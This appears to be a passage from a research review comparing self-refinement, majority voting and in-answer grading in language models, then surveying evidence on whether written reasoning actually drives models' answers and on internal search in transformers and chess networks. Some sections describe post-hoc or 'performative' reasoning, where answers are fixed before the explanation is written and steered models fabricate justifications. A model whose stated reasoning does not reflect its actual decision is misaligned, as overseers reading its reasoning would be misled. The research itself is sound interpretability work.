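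Stopping on the correct answer is misleading because the program never rewrites a right answer, so r in the model above is zero and accuracy can only go up. On a question with four options, a program that replaced each wrong choice with a random different one would fix a third of the errors per round without any criticism. A gain measured this way is therefore weak evidence that the language model can find its own mistakes.

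### Rewriting against sampling again

Most comparisons in the early disputes were between a rewritten answer and the first draft. Mirzaei instead compared rewriting with a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens, as in the experiment on choosing among samples. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine for three rounds and Reflexion in its published form, and added a forced version of Reflexion that skips the model's verdict and always makes three further attempts.

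| Model and benchmark | First answer only (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Vote at the same cost (%) | Forced Reflexion (%) | Vote at the same cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
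| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, the two methods scored between 3.6 and 10.1 points below the vote. By that size, choosing among samples scored almost as well as voting, but rewriting still did not.

In the first two columns of results, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six settings, after generating about five or six times as many tokens. The rewrites are unlikely to have corrected and spoiled equal numbers of answers in all five, so they probably changed very few final answers. If so, Self-Refine's deficit arises mostly because the program could have used the same tokens to generate more votes, and little of it comes from damage to correct answers.

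Forced Reflexion lowered the largest model's score on MATH-500 by 3.4 points compared with its first answer, or 5 questions out of 150, while the vote would have raised it by nearly 7 points. The 10-point gap between the two is clearly distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 15.0. Self-Refine's gap on the same benchmark is less certain. On the 109 questions with readable answers throughout, it shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer statistically significant.

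Ordinary Reflexion never retried with the smallest model, because the model judged its answer correct on all 300 questions, although more than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. The method therefore did no selection and produced only a single answer with a short verdict. It looked like one of the better methods because it used so little computation. The 3-billion-parameter model accepted its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 ones. Wording the request for a verdict differently might make the smallest model more critical, and Mirzaei did not run ordinary Reflexion on the largest model.

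Counting only generated tokens favours rewriting, because it leaves out the earlier text that each rewrite has to read. Rewriting is also slow, since each round has to wait for the previous one, whereas a program with enough hardware can draw sixteen samples at once. But mathematics may be an unfavourable test for criticism, because a sum is either right or wrong and can't improve in many small ways as a story can. In mathematics, a program can also take a vote among sampled answers, and Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism might well beat a single sample where no vote is possible.

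### Rewriting eight samples before a vote

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a model sample eight solutions and put each through four rounds. In each round, the model extended or rewrote the solution, criticised it and corrected it. A program then took a vote over the eight final versions, so it never compared an early version of a solution with a later one.

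On MATH500, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with an ordinary vote over eight samples and 58.0% when it rewrote the samples before voting. Rewriting raised the scores of three larger models by between 2.6 and 6.6 points on the same benchmark. These results seem to contradict Mirzaei's.

The comparison gave rewriting and the vote the same number of samples, but rewriting used far more computation because it adds 96 calls to the original eight. The study's compute table gives only differences, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). For the smallest model, rewriting used 728 more than the vote and 748 more than a single answer, so the vote used about 19 more than a single answer. If every sample takes about the same amount of computation, one sample used about 2.7 TFLOPs, the vote 22 and rewriting 750. Rewriting therefore used about 34 times as much computation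 as the vote it beat, enough for about 270 samples. By the same calculation, the ratio is about 6 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and more than 20 for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare methods at an equal budget. They report the points gained per thousand extra TFLOPs, but this figure is positive whenever extra computation helps at all, so it can't show that more votes would have helped less.

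A vote over 270 samples might not have reached 58% either, because the gains from voting level off as samples are added. But the low starting score suggests another explanation for the jump. On Mirzaei's MATH-500 questions, a model of the same family and size that had been trained to follow instructions scored 47% with one answer and 58% with a plain vote over eight. Bilal and colleagues don't label their small model as having had this training. If it didn't, many of its first drafts may have rambled or lacked a readable final answer, and rewriting may have helped mainly by finishing them. This is conjecture. If it is right, the gain is still real but is poor evidence that the model can find errors in its reasoning.

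Criticism contributed little to the gain. When the researchers removed it and kept the rewriting, the small model still scored 55.6%. So the criticism added 2.4 of the 28.6 points and required extra calls.

A rewrite can follow its criticism only loosely, as in one geometry problem that the study presents as a success. The correct angle was 28 degrees, and the solution already gave 28 before the criticism that the researchers single out as decisive. That criticism proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34 degrees. The corrected version did not use the equation and reached 28 again by a different argument. Of the other seven solutions, four also ended at 28 and three were wrong. One of those three had been right after the second and third rounds but became wrong in the fourth.

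For some models and rounds, the corrections broke more individual solutions than they repaired, yet the votes still improved. This can happen because a vote can stay right even when some of the solutions become wrong. Suppose all eight solutions to one question are right and rewriting breaks three of them. Five are still right, so the vote doesn't change. On another question, four solutions share a wrong answer, three are right and one gives some other answer. If rewriting repairs two of the four, the vote changes from wrong to right. Across the two questions, rewriting has broken three solutions and repaired only two, but one more vote is correct.

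### Revising a solution or starting a new one

In October 2026 several of the same researchers published *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a comparison at equal compute. They studied when a program should stop revising a solution and draw a new one. Their program starts with four samples and sends each back to the model with a fixed prompt to correct any errors or else reproduce the text exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, so the same input always gives the same output. If a revision matches its input token for token, revising it again would change nothing. The program then keeps that solution's answer as a vote and uses the freed computation for a fresh sample.

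Stopping when a rewrite exactly repeats an earlier answer saves work, but it doesn't check whether the answer is right. The repetition suggests that further rewriting won't change the answer, but the process never compared the quality of the answers it produced.

With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and up to 800 TFLOPs per question, this revising method and plain voting both scored 84.6% on MATH500. Their scores were also within noise of each other on two smaller competition sets, but voting led by up to 7.3 points on two other sets. On MATH500, the revising method ended with about 15 votes per question and plain voting with about 93, so the revised answers must have been better on average or less prone to the same mistakes.

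In the August study, the same model scored 81.6% on MATH500 after rewriting. In October, voting alone reached 83.2% with 200 TFLOPs per question, roughly the compute needed to generate 25 samples. The set-ups differ, but this adds to the doubt about whether rewriting justified the compute it used in August.

Bilal and colleagues counted the repairs and breakages on MATH500 for several kinds of revision:

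| Kind of revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-step correction, with new samples replacing finished ones | 663 | 357 |
| One-step correction, four rounds on four samples | 173 | 96 |
| Separate criticism, then correction, with new samples | 244 | 258 |
| Repeated continuation with random sampling | 218 | 278 |

The totals cover different numbers of revisions, so only the balance within each row is comparable. Adding a separate criticism changed that balance from more repairs than breaks to slightly fewer, the opposite of what the August study found when it removed the criticism. The separate criticism lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on MATH500 and made no clear difference on the other benchmarks. With repeated continuation, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. In the repair-and-break model, accuracy falls like this when it starts above the procedure's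 limit.

Even where revision helped, 49% of first revisions reproduced their input exactly, and answers rarely changed after four rounds. So c and r both shrink towards zero, and accuracy levels off well short of the limit that constant rates would predict. Revising a solution raised its accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points in total. Replacing finished samples with new ones raised the accuracy of the vote by 3 to 6 points.

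Across models and benchmarks, the balance of repairs and breakages predicted whether revision or voting would do better, with a correlation of 0.76. Where breakages were more common, voting was 8.7 points better on average. On LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, voting beat revision for all five models tested, by as much as 20 points. Revision did better by 7 to 14.5 points in two settings with a Gemma model, but mostly by repairing the format. About 40% of that model's samples ended with an answer in the required form before revision, and nearly all did afterwards. Something similar may have happened to the small model in August.

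Unlike a vote, revision can correct a mistake that most samples share. One problem was to name the shape described by the equation (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10. It is an ellipse, but the equation looks like a circle's, and voting returned "circle" by 34 votes to 27. In the revising program, one solution's final answer stayed "circle" through two revisions, although the second revision included a correct derivation of an ellipse. The third revision kept the derivation and changed the conclusion, and "ellipse" won the final vote by 13 to 5.

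The revising program was also faster in one test, with a median of 78.5 seconds per question against 176.5 for voting, but that test limited how many samples could run at a time. When both methods had the same limit on sequential steps, they were equally accurate on MATH500, and voting needed less than half as much computation as revising.

### Translating again

Translation is closer to the work that self-refinement was designed for and, as with stories, there are few identical answers for a vote to count. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) studied translations from English into six languages. Their program repeated one request, "Please translate again for a better version", without asking for criticism.

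One study compared the newest draft of a translation with the best draft so far. Quality rose clearly in the second round, and human judges preferred the second version to the first for accuracy, fluency and style. For Qwen3-32B, the COMET score, an automatic measure of quality, rose from 81.3 to 82.1. The third round added almost nothing to that score, and after about five rounds quality levelled off or began to fall. When a separate scoring model chose the best of thirty drafts, the score reached 83.3. The later rounds produced better translations, but the newest draft was often not one of them, so a procedure that always returns the latest draft loses these gains.

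The scoring model also chose among thirty independent translations, allowing a fair comparison with rewriting. Rewriting produced better candidates when there were few rounds. At thirty rounds, the human judges found the chosen rewrites more fluent and better in style, but the chosen independent translations more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as old translations accumulate in the context. Consistent with this, showing the model only its first and most recent translations raised the COMET score to 83.7, slightly above the 83.5 for independent samples.

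The methods again do different amounts of work in the same number of rounds. If the context keeps every draft, the model reads earlier translations 435 times in total over thirty rounds, whereas with independent sampling it reads none. The shortened context removes most of this extra reading.

A second attempt can improve a translation even if nobody has criticised the first. Wu and colleagues point out that a model translating from left to right can't draw on its own translation of what comes later. They tested this with pairs of neighbouring sentences, arranged so that each sentence appeared once in first place and once in second. On the first attempt, the model translated sentences worse when they came first. On the second attempt, with a complete draft available, this difference disappeared. At least part of the improvement that people attribute to reflection therefore comes from having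 the whole text to work from.

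## Experiments on listing, grading and choosing within one answer

When a model lists, grades and chooses within one answer, nothing forces its recommendation to match its grades. If it rates Copper Kettle highest of its café names and then recommends it, the grade may have led to the choice, or an earlier preference may have produced both, in which case the text only describes a search.

The model will usually recommend its top-rated name whether or not it used the grades to choose, so an experimenter has to change the grades and see whether the choice changes. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for rival options that a model wrote and graded itself. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the separate steps and from research on written reasoning in general.

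### How much listed candidates differ

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to each GSM8K word problem from five Qwen3 models. The first drew five independent samples, the second asked for several different solutions in one answer, and the third asked for five solutions one at a time, showing the model its earlier ones. The table gives the range across the five models.

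| Measure | Independent samples | List in one answer | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable solutions per problem | 4.2–5.0 | 2.3–3.9 | 4.2–5.0 |
| Distinct wording (%) | 33–48 | 66–73 | 60–70 |
| Distinct calculation steps (%) | 31–48 | 56–65 | 56–80 |
| Different final answers per problem | 1.05–1.24 | 1.03–1.19 | 1.03–1.25 |
| Coverage (%) | 93–96 | 79–94 | 83–92 |

Listed solutions varied much more than independent samples in wording and method, but not in their final answers. Lists had lower coverage with every model, partly because they contained fewer readable solutions. Having fewer solutions also makes lists look more varied, because there are fewer chances for repetition. But solutions requested one at a time were about as numerous as independent samples and still varied more in wording.

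A model in thinking mode reasons once before writing the whole list, so all the solutions can draw on the same reasoning. If that reasoning contains a mistake, the list may repeat it in different words, and a grader would then find no correct answer among solutions that look varied.

For café names, variety is useful in itself. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly ideas generated in sequence reached new categories. Each further idea added 1.02 categories on average with an ordinary request and 1.11 with a step-by-step prompt, an improvement of about 8% that is unlikely to be due to chance. The original version of that prompt has the model list titles, check that they are bold and different, and revise them. When the model played ordinary people, the step-by-step prompt made a similar difference, but chance could explain it.

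On creative tasks, many independent samples can express the same idea. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) describes a compromise in which one planning call names several broad directions and later calls generate candidates separately within each. For cafés, the plan might name local history, animals and kitchen equipment. The candidates then vary without the model imitating earlier ones.

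### Grades that depend on their neighbours

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied models that judged many unrelated items in one prompt, and found that the verdict on an item depended on the items around it. Most of the effect came from the order of the neighbours and the item's own place among them. The choice of items accounted for 11% to 22% of the effect. They also showed, by editing a single generation, that later verdicts respond both to the neighbours' texts and to the model's own earlier verdicts.

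Shuffling the items and taking a majority vote over nine orderings still left 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts. One reason is that voting over orderings can't remove the effect of which items are present. Another is that, in Xie and Alanwar's model, a verdict flips when a score crosses a threshold. The flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds to the scores, so cutting that variance to a quarter only halves the flips. Choosing a winner is similar if the top two candidates are close, since a small shift in either grade can reverse their order.

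Grading one candidate on several criteria together causes related problems. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging criteria together was less accurate than judging them separately in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, approve more often and agree less with its own written critiques. The effects on the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, were smaller or mixed. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) attached a randomly chosen low score to the answer under review, presented it as the result of an earlier round, and concluded that such scores make the next score less independent.

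Even grades from separate calls might not predict which option a model picks. Suppose it prefers Fern to Moth, Moth to Copper Kettle, and Copper Kettle to Fern. No three grades can reproduce those choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more of this inconsistency than random noise would produce, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large discrepancies between the preferences models gave when asked in different ways, and noted that people are inconsistent too. If a model recommends an option it didn't grade highest, that therefore doesn't prove the grading was a pretence, because the model may judge differently when rating than when choosing.

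*Prism-1* (2026) removes the influence of order and competing options by restricting what the network can read. Each option goes into its own block, which starts at the same position after the shared context and can't draw on the other blocks. Adding a poor option therefore can't change which of the existing ones wins. The method produces accurate scores, but only by preventing the network from reading the options together.

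### Changing the marks and asking again

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether written grades decide the result. In one task, a model read a student's chemistry answer, marked six to eight checklist items as true or false, and gave a total score based on fixed weights. The researchers then flipped some of the marks and asked for the score again. A model that used its checklist should give a total that matches the changed marks. They ran similar tests on fact-checking, claims about tables, and step-by-step traces of short computer programs, with twelve models of up to 235 billion parameters.

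The researchers measured how often a model's result matched its own marks, and how often it matched both those marks and the edited ones. The second rate was lower by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. They concluded that such checklists influence the result but don't reliably determine it.

The average hides two different patterns, which are clearest in the largest models:

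| Model and task | Result matches original marks (%) | Result matches edited marks (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, chemistry | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| Qwen3-235B, chemistry | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B, program traces | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B, program traces | 74 | 17 | 16 |

On the chemistry task, these models followed the edited marks as often as their own. Occasional addition errors could explain the whole gap, because two independent totals that are right 85% and 86% of the time would both be right 73% of the time. On program traces, the models mostly ignored the edit. They could work out the output directly from the program, so they didn't need the trace.

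When the researchers had models pass the marks to a tool that calculated the result, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. The tool does the same job as the line of code in best-of-n. Instructions were less reliable. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the edited checklist as the ultimate truth raised the share of cases where the model matched both times from 52% to 63% on chemistry, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model on examples that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73%.

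A graded list of café names resembles both tasks. Finding the highest of ten numbers is easier than adding weighted marks, so a model should have no trouble using its grades to choose a name. But it can also judge the names directly, just as it could read the program. The chemistry task involved scoring one answer rather than choosing among several, so its result doesn't show whether the grades or the direct judgement matters more.

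Editing text may also exaggerate the original text's influence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with direct changes to the activations that represent a step. About three-quarters of the stated steps affected the answer when measured by the direct method, which is strong evidence that written steps can influence a model's answer. Text edits gave a higher share in every condition. The experiments used a simple lookup task and small Qwen3 models.

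### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning

Four studies from 2026 looked for decisions that language models make before writing the reasoning that seems to produce them. All four concern reasoning in general, not graded lists.

Two of the studies rely mainly on linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict something, such as whether the model will answer yes or no. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether the model uses it. Researchers find the direction in which the activations for "yes" differ from those for "no", push the activations along it while the model writes, and check whether the answer changes.

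Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applied both methods to five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions, and the probes read the activations just before the first word of that reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.99 or higher on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether statements about sport were plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. Writing out the reasoning generally helped most on the logic puzzles, so the models were probably still working out the answer as they wrote.

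Steering changed answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. It could also change the reasoning to fit the new answer. One steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to defend a wrong answer. The researchers steered every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than changing an earlier decision. Steering had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length.

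Cox and colleagues also altered the written reasoning. On the anachronism questions, replacing it with an ellipsis changed 2% to 14% of answers, depending on the model. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52% to 78%. The models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often followed it when it supported a different answer. Grades could work the same way. They might normally match a preference the model already has, but override that preference if somebody edits them.

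Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models have already decided to use a software tool when they start to reason. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, with scores above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The researchers report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and 11% to 79% at the strongest settings with reasoning switched on. A steering direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

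In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. As in Cox and colleagues' experiment, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the flips don't isolate the effect of a decision made before writing.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that early commitment depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on easier questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and harder ones from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the activations, and another language model judged from the text whether the reasoning had reached an answer. Plain linear probes did hardly better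 than chance, so the researchers used probes that learn which earlier tokens to weight most heavily.

Their measure of performative reasoning is the difference between the rates at which predictions from the text and from the activations become more accurate as the reasoning continues. It is near zero if the two improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227. These are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. On the easy MMLU questions, the answer could be predicted from the activations almost from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 evidently needed to reason on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

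Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to select a tool, the answer almost never changed. Stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question while reducing accuracy by 2%. But an early answer that matches the final one may have been only a guess, which the later reasoning checked and happened to confirm.

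These tasks gave the model its options in advance. A model asked to name a café has to come up with the options itself, so it may form a preference before writing the list, while writing it, or only when it starts to grade. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is also different from predicting which option the model will choose. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that a probe could predict after four tokens whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, with a score of 0.84. The score was lower within the easy problems (0.77) and within the hard ones (0.72), so the probe was partly detecting difficulty, which doesn't help to choose among solutions to the same problem.

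### A readable answer need not be a decision

A model that compares several candidates in its reasoning has to name them. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, and a probe may detect that information rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training separate probes to predict the next candidate the model would mention and its final answer.

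The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidates and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In another experiment, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. This switched the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%.

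This problem would be especially serious in a graded list, which consists almost entirely of candidates and comments on them. A probe placed just before the seventh café name might predict "Moth" because Moth is the next word, even if the model later recommends Copper Kettle.

But the objection doesn't account for all the evidence for early answers. Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The probes predicted the final answer much better than they predicted the next option mentioned, even before any option letter had appeared in the text. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes didn't train properly. Han and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, but it failed its checks, so it doesn't count against Cox and colleagues' results.

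### A direct test with three café names

Suppose a model lists Copper Kettle, Fern and Moth, and rates them 9, 7 and 6. An experimenter can stop it before the recommendation, change what it has written, and let it continue 100 times from each version. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text before the recommendation | Copper Kettle | Fern | Moth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 90 | 7 | 3 |
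| Copper Kettle's and Moth's grades swapped | 30 | 8 | 62 |
| Grades removed | 84 | 10 | 6 |

Swapping the grades reduces Copper Kettle's recommendations by 60, so written grades can control the choice. Removing the grades lowers the count by only 6, to near 90, so the model would usually have picked the same name without grading anything. An overseer could therefore change this model's choice by editing its grades, but asking for grades did little to improve that choice.

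The experiment needs more than one list, because a model's top-rated name will often be the one it would have chosen without grading. The most informative lists are those where the two differ. If the model usually recommends the top-rated name on those lists, grading has changed the outcome, and human judges can then assess whether the new choices are better.

The test needs some controls. A 6 beside the comment "short and vivid" looks like a mistake, so the swapped grades should come with matching comments, ideally from another run in which the same model preferred Moth. Removing the grades also removes forward passes, which might have helped the model choose, so another version should replace them with irrelevant text of the same length. The experimenter should also present the names in all six orders with their grades attached. If Copper Kettle gets 90 recommendations when listed first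 and 60 when listed last, with a grade of 9 both times, position also affects the choice.

Grading each name in a separate call would show whether the list distorted the grades. If Moth gets a 9 on its own and a 6 after Copper Kettle, a model that picks the name it graded highest in the list will still choose differently from a best-of-n program that uses the separate grades.

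## Evidence for search inside the network

Editing a model's written grades can show whether they influence its recommendation, but not whether the network had already compared several names in its activations before it wrote anything. Such a comparison would be internal search, which requires several candidates, an evaluation of each, and a choice that depends on the evaluations. A network may also look ahead by representing just one later word or move, without considering any alternatives.

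### How much fits into one forward pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which a fixed stack of layers processes every position in the text. Each position has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention copies information between positions, usually only from earlier ones to later ones. Each layer has its own weights and applies them at every position.

This design fixes the number of steps in a pass and also makes it hard to repeat a step. *Searching for Search* points out that a layer can't feed its output back into itself, so a network that needs the same subroutine several times in a row has to learn it separately in several layers.

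Suppose the network has forty layers and needs five to judge how easy a café name is to remember. If it judged names one after another, it could judge at most eight, and training would have to build the evaluator eight times. It could judge ten names at once in five layers at a single position, but it would need a separate copy of the evaluator for each name, because one set of weights can't process ten sets of activations at the same position.

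A transformer can choose among names already written in the text much more easily than among names that exist only in its activations. Each written name has its own positions, so the network can apply one evaluator to all ten at once, and a later position can collect the results and pick the highest. This works only if the criterion comes before the names, because the positions that hold the names can't attend to later text.

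### Whether training would favour search

The main reason to expect a network to search internally is that search can encode a complicated policy compactly. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a book of chess openings. A program that works out the consequences of moves could be much shorter than the book and might arrive at the same moves. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to produce simpler solutions, which would make the program more likely than the book.

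A post called *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* objects that short programs are often slow. For example, sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order takes little code but a very long time. In deep learning, developers fix the amount of computation per pass in advance, and training looks for the weights that perform best within that limit. Computation used on rejected candidates is then unavailable for producing a better answer directly. The post predicts that networks will instead learn large collections of rules of thumb, except on tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

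One commenter replied that a network could learn both, using rules of thumb to make a small search efficient, and the post's author agreed that search is a matter of degree. Another made the objection described earlier, that search need not involve listing complete solutions. *Searching for Search* develops this point with examples from chess. Strong players remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, so they have fewer possibilities to consider. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Players also search over constraints. If the opponent is threatening checkmate, every acceptable plan must deal with the threat, so players can rule out most moves without examining them.

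A network that searched in this way would need far fewer evaluations than the budget argument assumes. It would also be hard to detect, because a researcher who looked only for complete candidate moves in the activations would find none. Neither side's argument can show what trained networks do.

### Picking the largest value without writing

An informal experiment in 2024 directly compared hidden and written search in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each option consisted of a position and a short list of digits, and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero. The model had to name the option with the highest value. For example, if the options were position 2 in [3, 2, 1] (worth 1), position 0 in [2, 1, 3] (worth 2) and position 1 in [2, 3, 1] (worth 3), the correct answer was the third.

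The experiment had three versions. In the first, the model explained its reasoning before answering. In the second, it read the instructions, then the options, and had to reply with a single letter. The third also required a single letter but put the options before the instructions. There, nothing the model had read by the time it reached the options called for looking up those particular digits, so it had to do nearly all the computation in the last few positions.

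Both models did far better with written reasoning. In the hidden versions, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came first or last, while GPT-4-turbo had some success only when they came first. We would expect this pattern if a network can evaluate each option while processing that option's tokens but can't evaluate several together at the end.

However, the third version may have been too hard because the model struggled to look up the digits, rather than to compare them. When the experimenter showed GPT-4-turbo a single option and only then asked for its value, the model did almost as badly, and worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. A fairer test would use values that the model can easily recall after reading the options. The experimenter also spent only a day on the work and did little to refine the prompts, though one reader who was testing GPT-3.5-turbo on repeated permutations found the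 same benefit from putting the instructions first.

In the hidden versions, the models produced only a letter, so we can't tell from a correct answer how the network reached it. The user supplied all the candidates. GPT-4-turbo's success when the instructions came first is therefore evidence that it could evaluate options and choose among them in its activations, but not that it could generate them there.

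In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, from the Qwen3 family, on twelve kinds of problem, with and without written reasoning. Without it, the models performed close to chance on two of them, Parity and Cycle. In Parity, the model must say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it is given a list of connections that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether two points lie on the same loop. Parity needs many steps but no search, so failure there reflects the limit on serial computation. Cycle is closer to a search problem. Qwen3 models are small by current standards, and a larger network might get further in one pass.

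### Searching a graph

A transformer can learn this kind of problem, despite the failure on Cycle. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on graphs made of points and one-way connections. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next point on a route between them. One six-layer network solved nearly every new problem on graphs of up to 41 points.

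The researchers traced the network's calculations by changing individual attention links and seeing which changes affected the answer. They concluded that the network works on every point in the graph at once, building up the set of points that can be reached from each. Suppose the connections run from A to B, B to C, and so on to I. After the first stage, the set for A contains B, one step away. The network then merges this set with the set for B, which adds C, two steps away. The next merge extends the set to E, four steps away, and the one after that to I, eight steps away. The reach can double with every layer, so a few layers can cover quite long routes.

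Of the studies of network internals discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a complete search. The network takes the possible next points as candidates, tests whether the goal can be reached from them, and bases its output on the result. The user can also change the goal by naming a different point in the input. But the test only separates reachable points from unreachable ones, so the network doesn't rank the candidates. The analysis followed information along the correct route, so it reveals less about how the network rules out the wrong next points.

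The design also suits a transformer unusually well. Every point has its own position in the text, so the network can work on all of them in parallel without extra copies of its merging step.

Training produced this algorithm only under favourable conditions. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on those did poorly on longer routes. Saparov and colleagues had to construct graphs in which shortcuts didn't help and routes of all lengths were equally common. This fits the exception for randomised mazes. A network trained on problems that required a lookahead of up to 12 steps could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more.

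Larger graphs were also harder to learn. With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and on graphs of 31 points, bigger networks were no more reliable at finding the solution. Saparov and colleagues then let the network write out its search step by step. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. They conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search, but accept that much larger models might behave differently. Because these were tiny networks trained only on this task, the result is stronger evidence that a transformer can search internally than of what large language models will do.

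### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a network with an external tree search. The network learns to predict which moves the search will examine most, so the network compresses the results of that search into a single forward pass. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats the similar network in AlphaZero as an uncertain case.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without the external search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate position for each square of the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. The first move is the network's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's follow-up.

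The researchers' main method was activation patching. They altered the board slightly so that a different move became best, ran the network on the altered board, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. If the copied activations greatly reduce the odds of the correct move, that square held information the network needed. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average reduction was 0.55.

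An attention link also carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this link, which is a single number, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move's square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

So the network represents a future move, and this representation influences its current choice. Jenner and colleagues say that they examined only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also selected difficult positions, where looking ahead is most useful.

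Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison. The study used 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good lines of play a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. Information also seemed to flow back from later moves separately within each line. Cruz found weak evidence that the network looked as far ahead as the seventh move.

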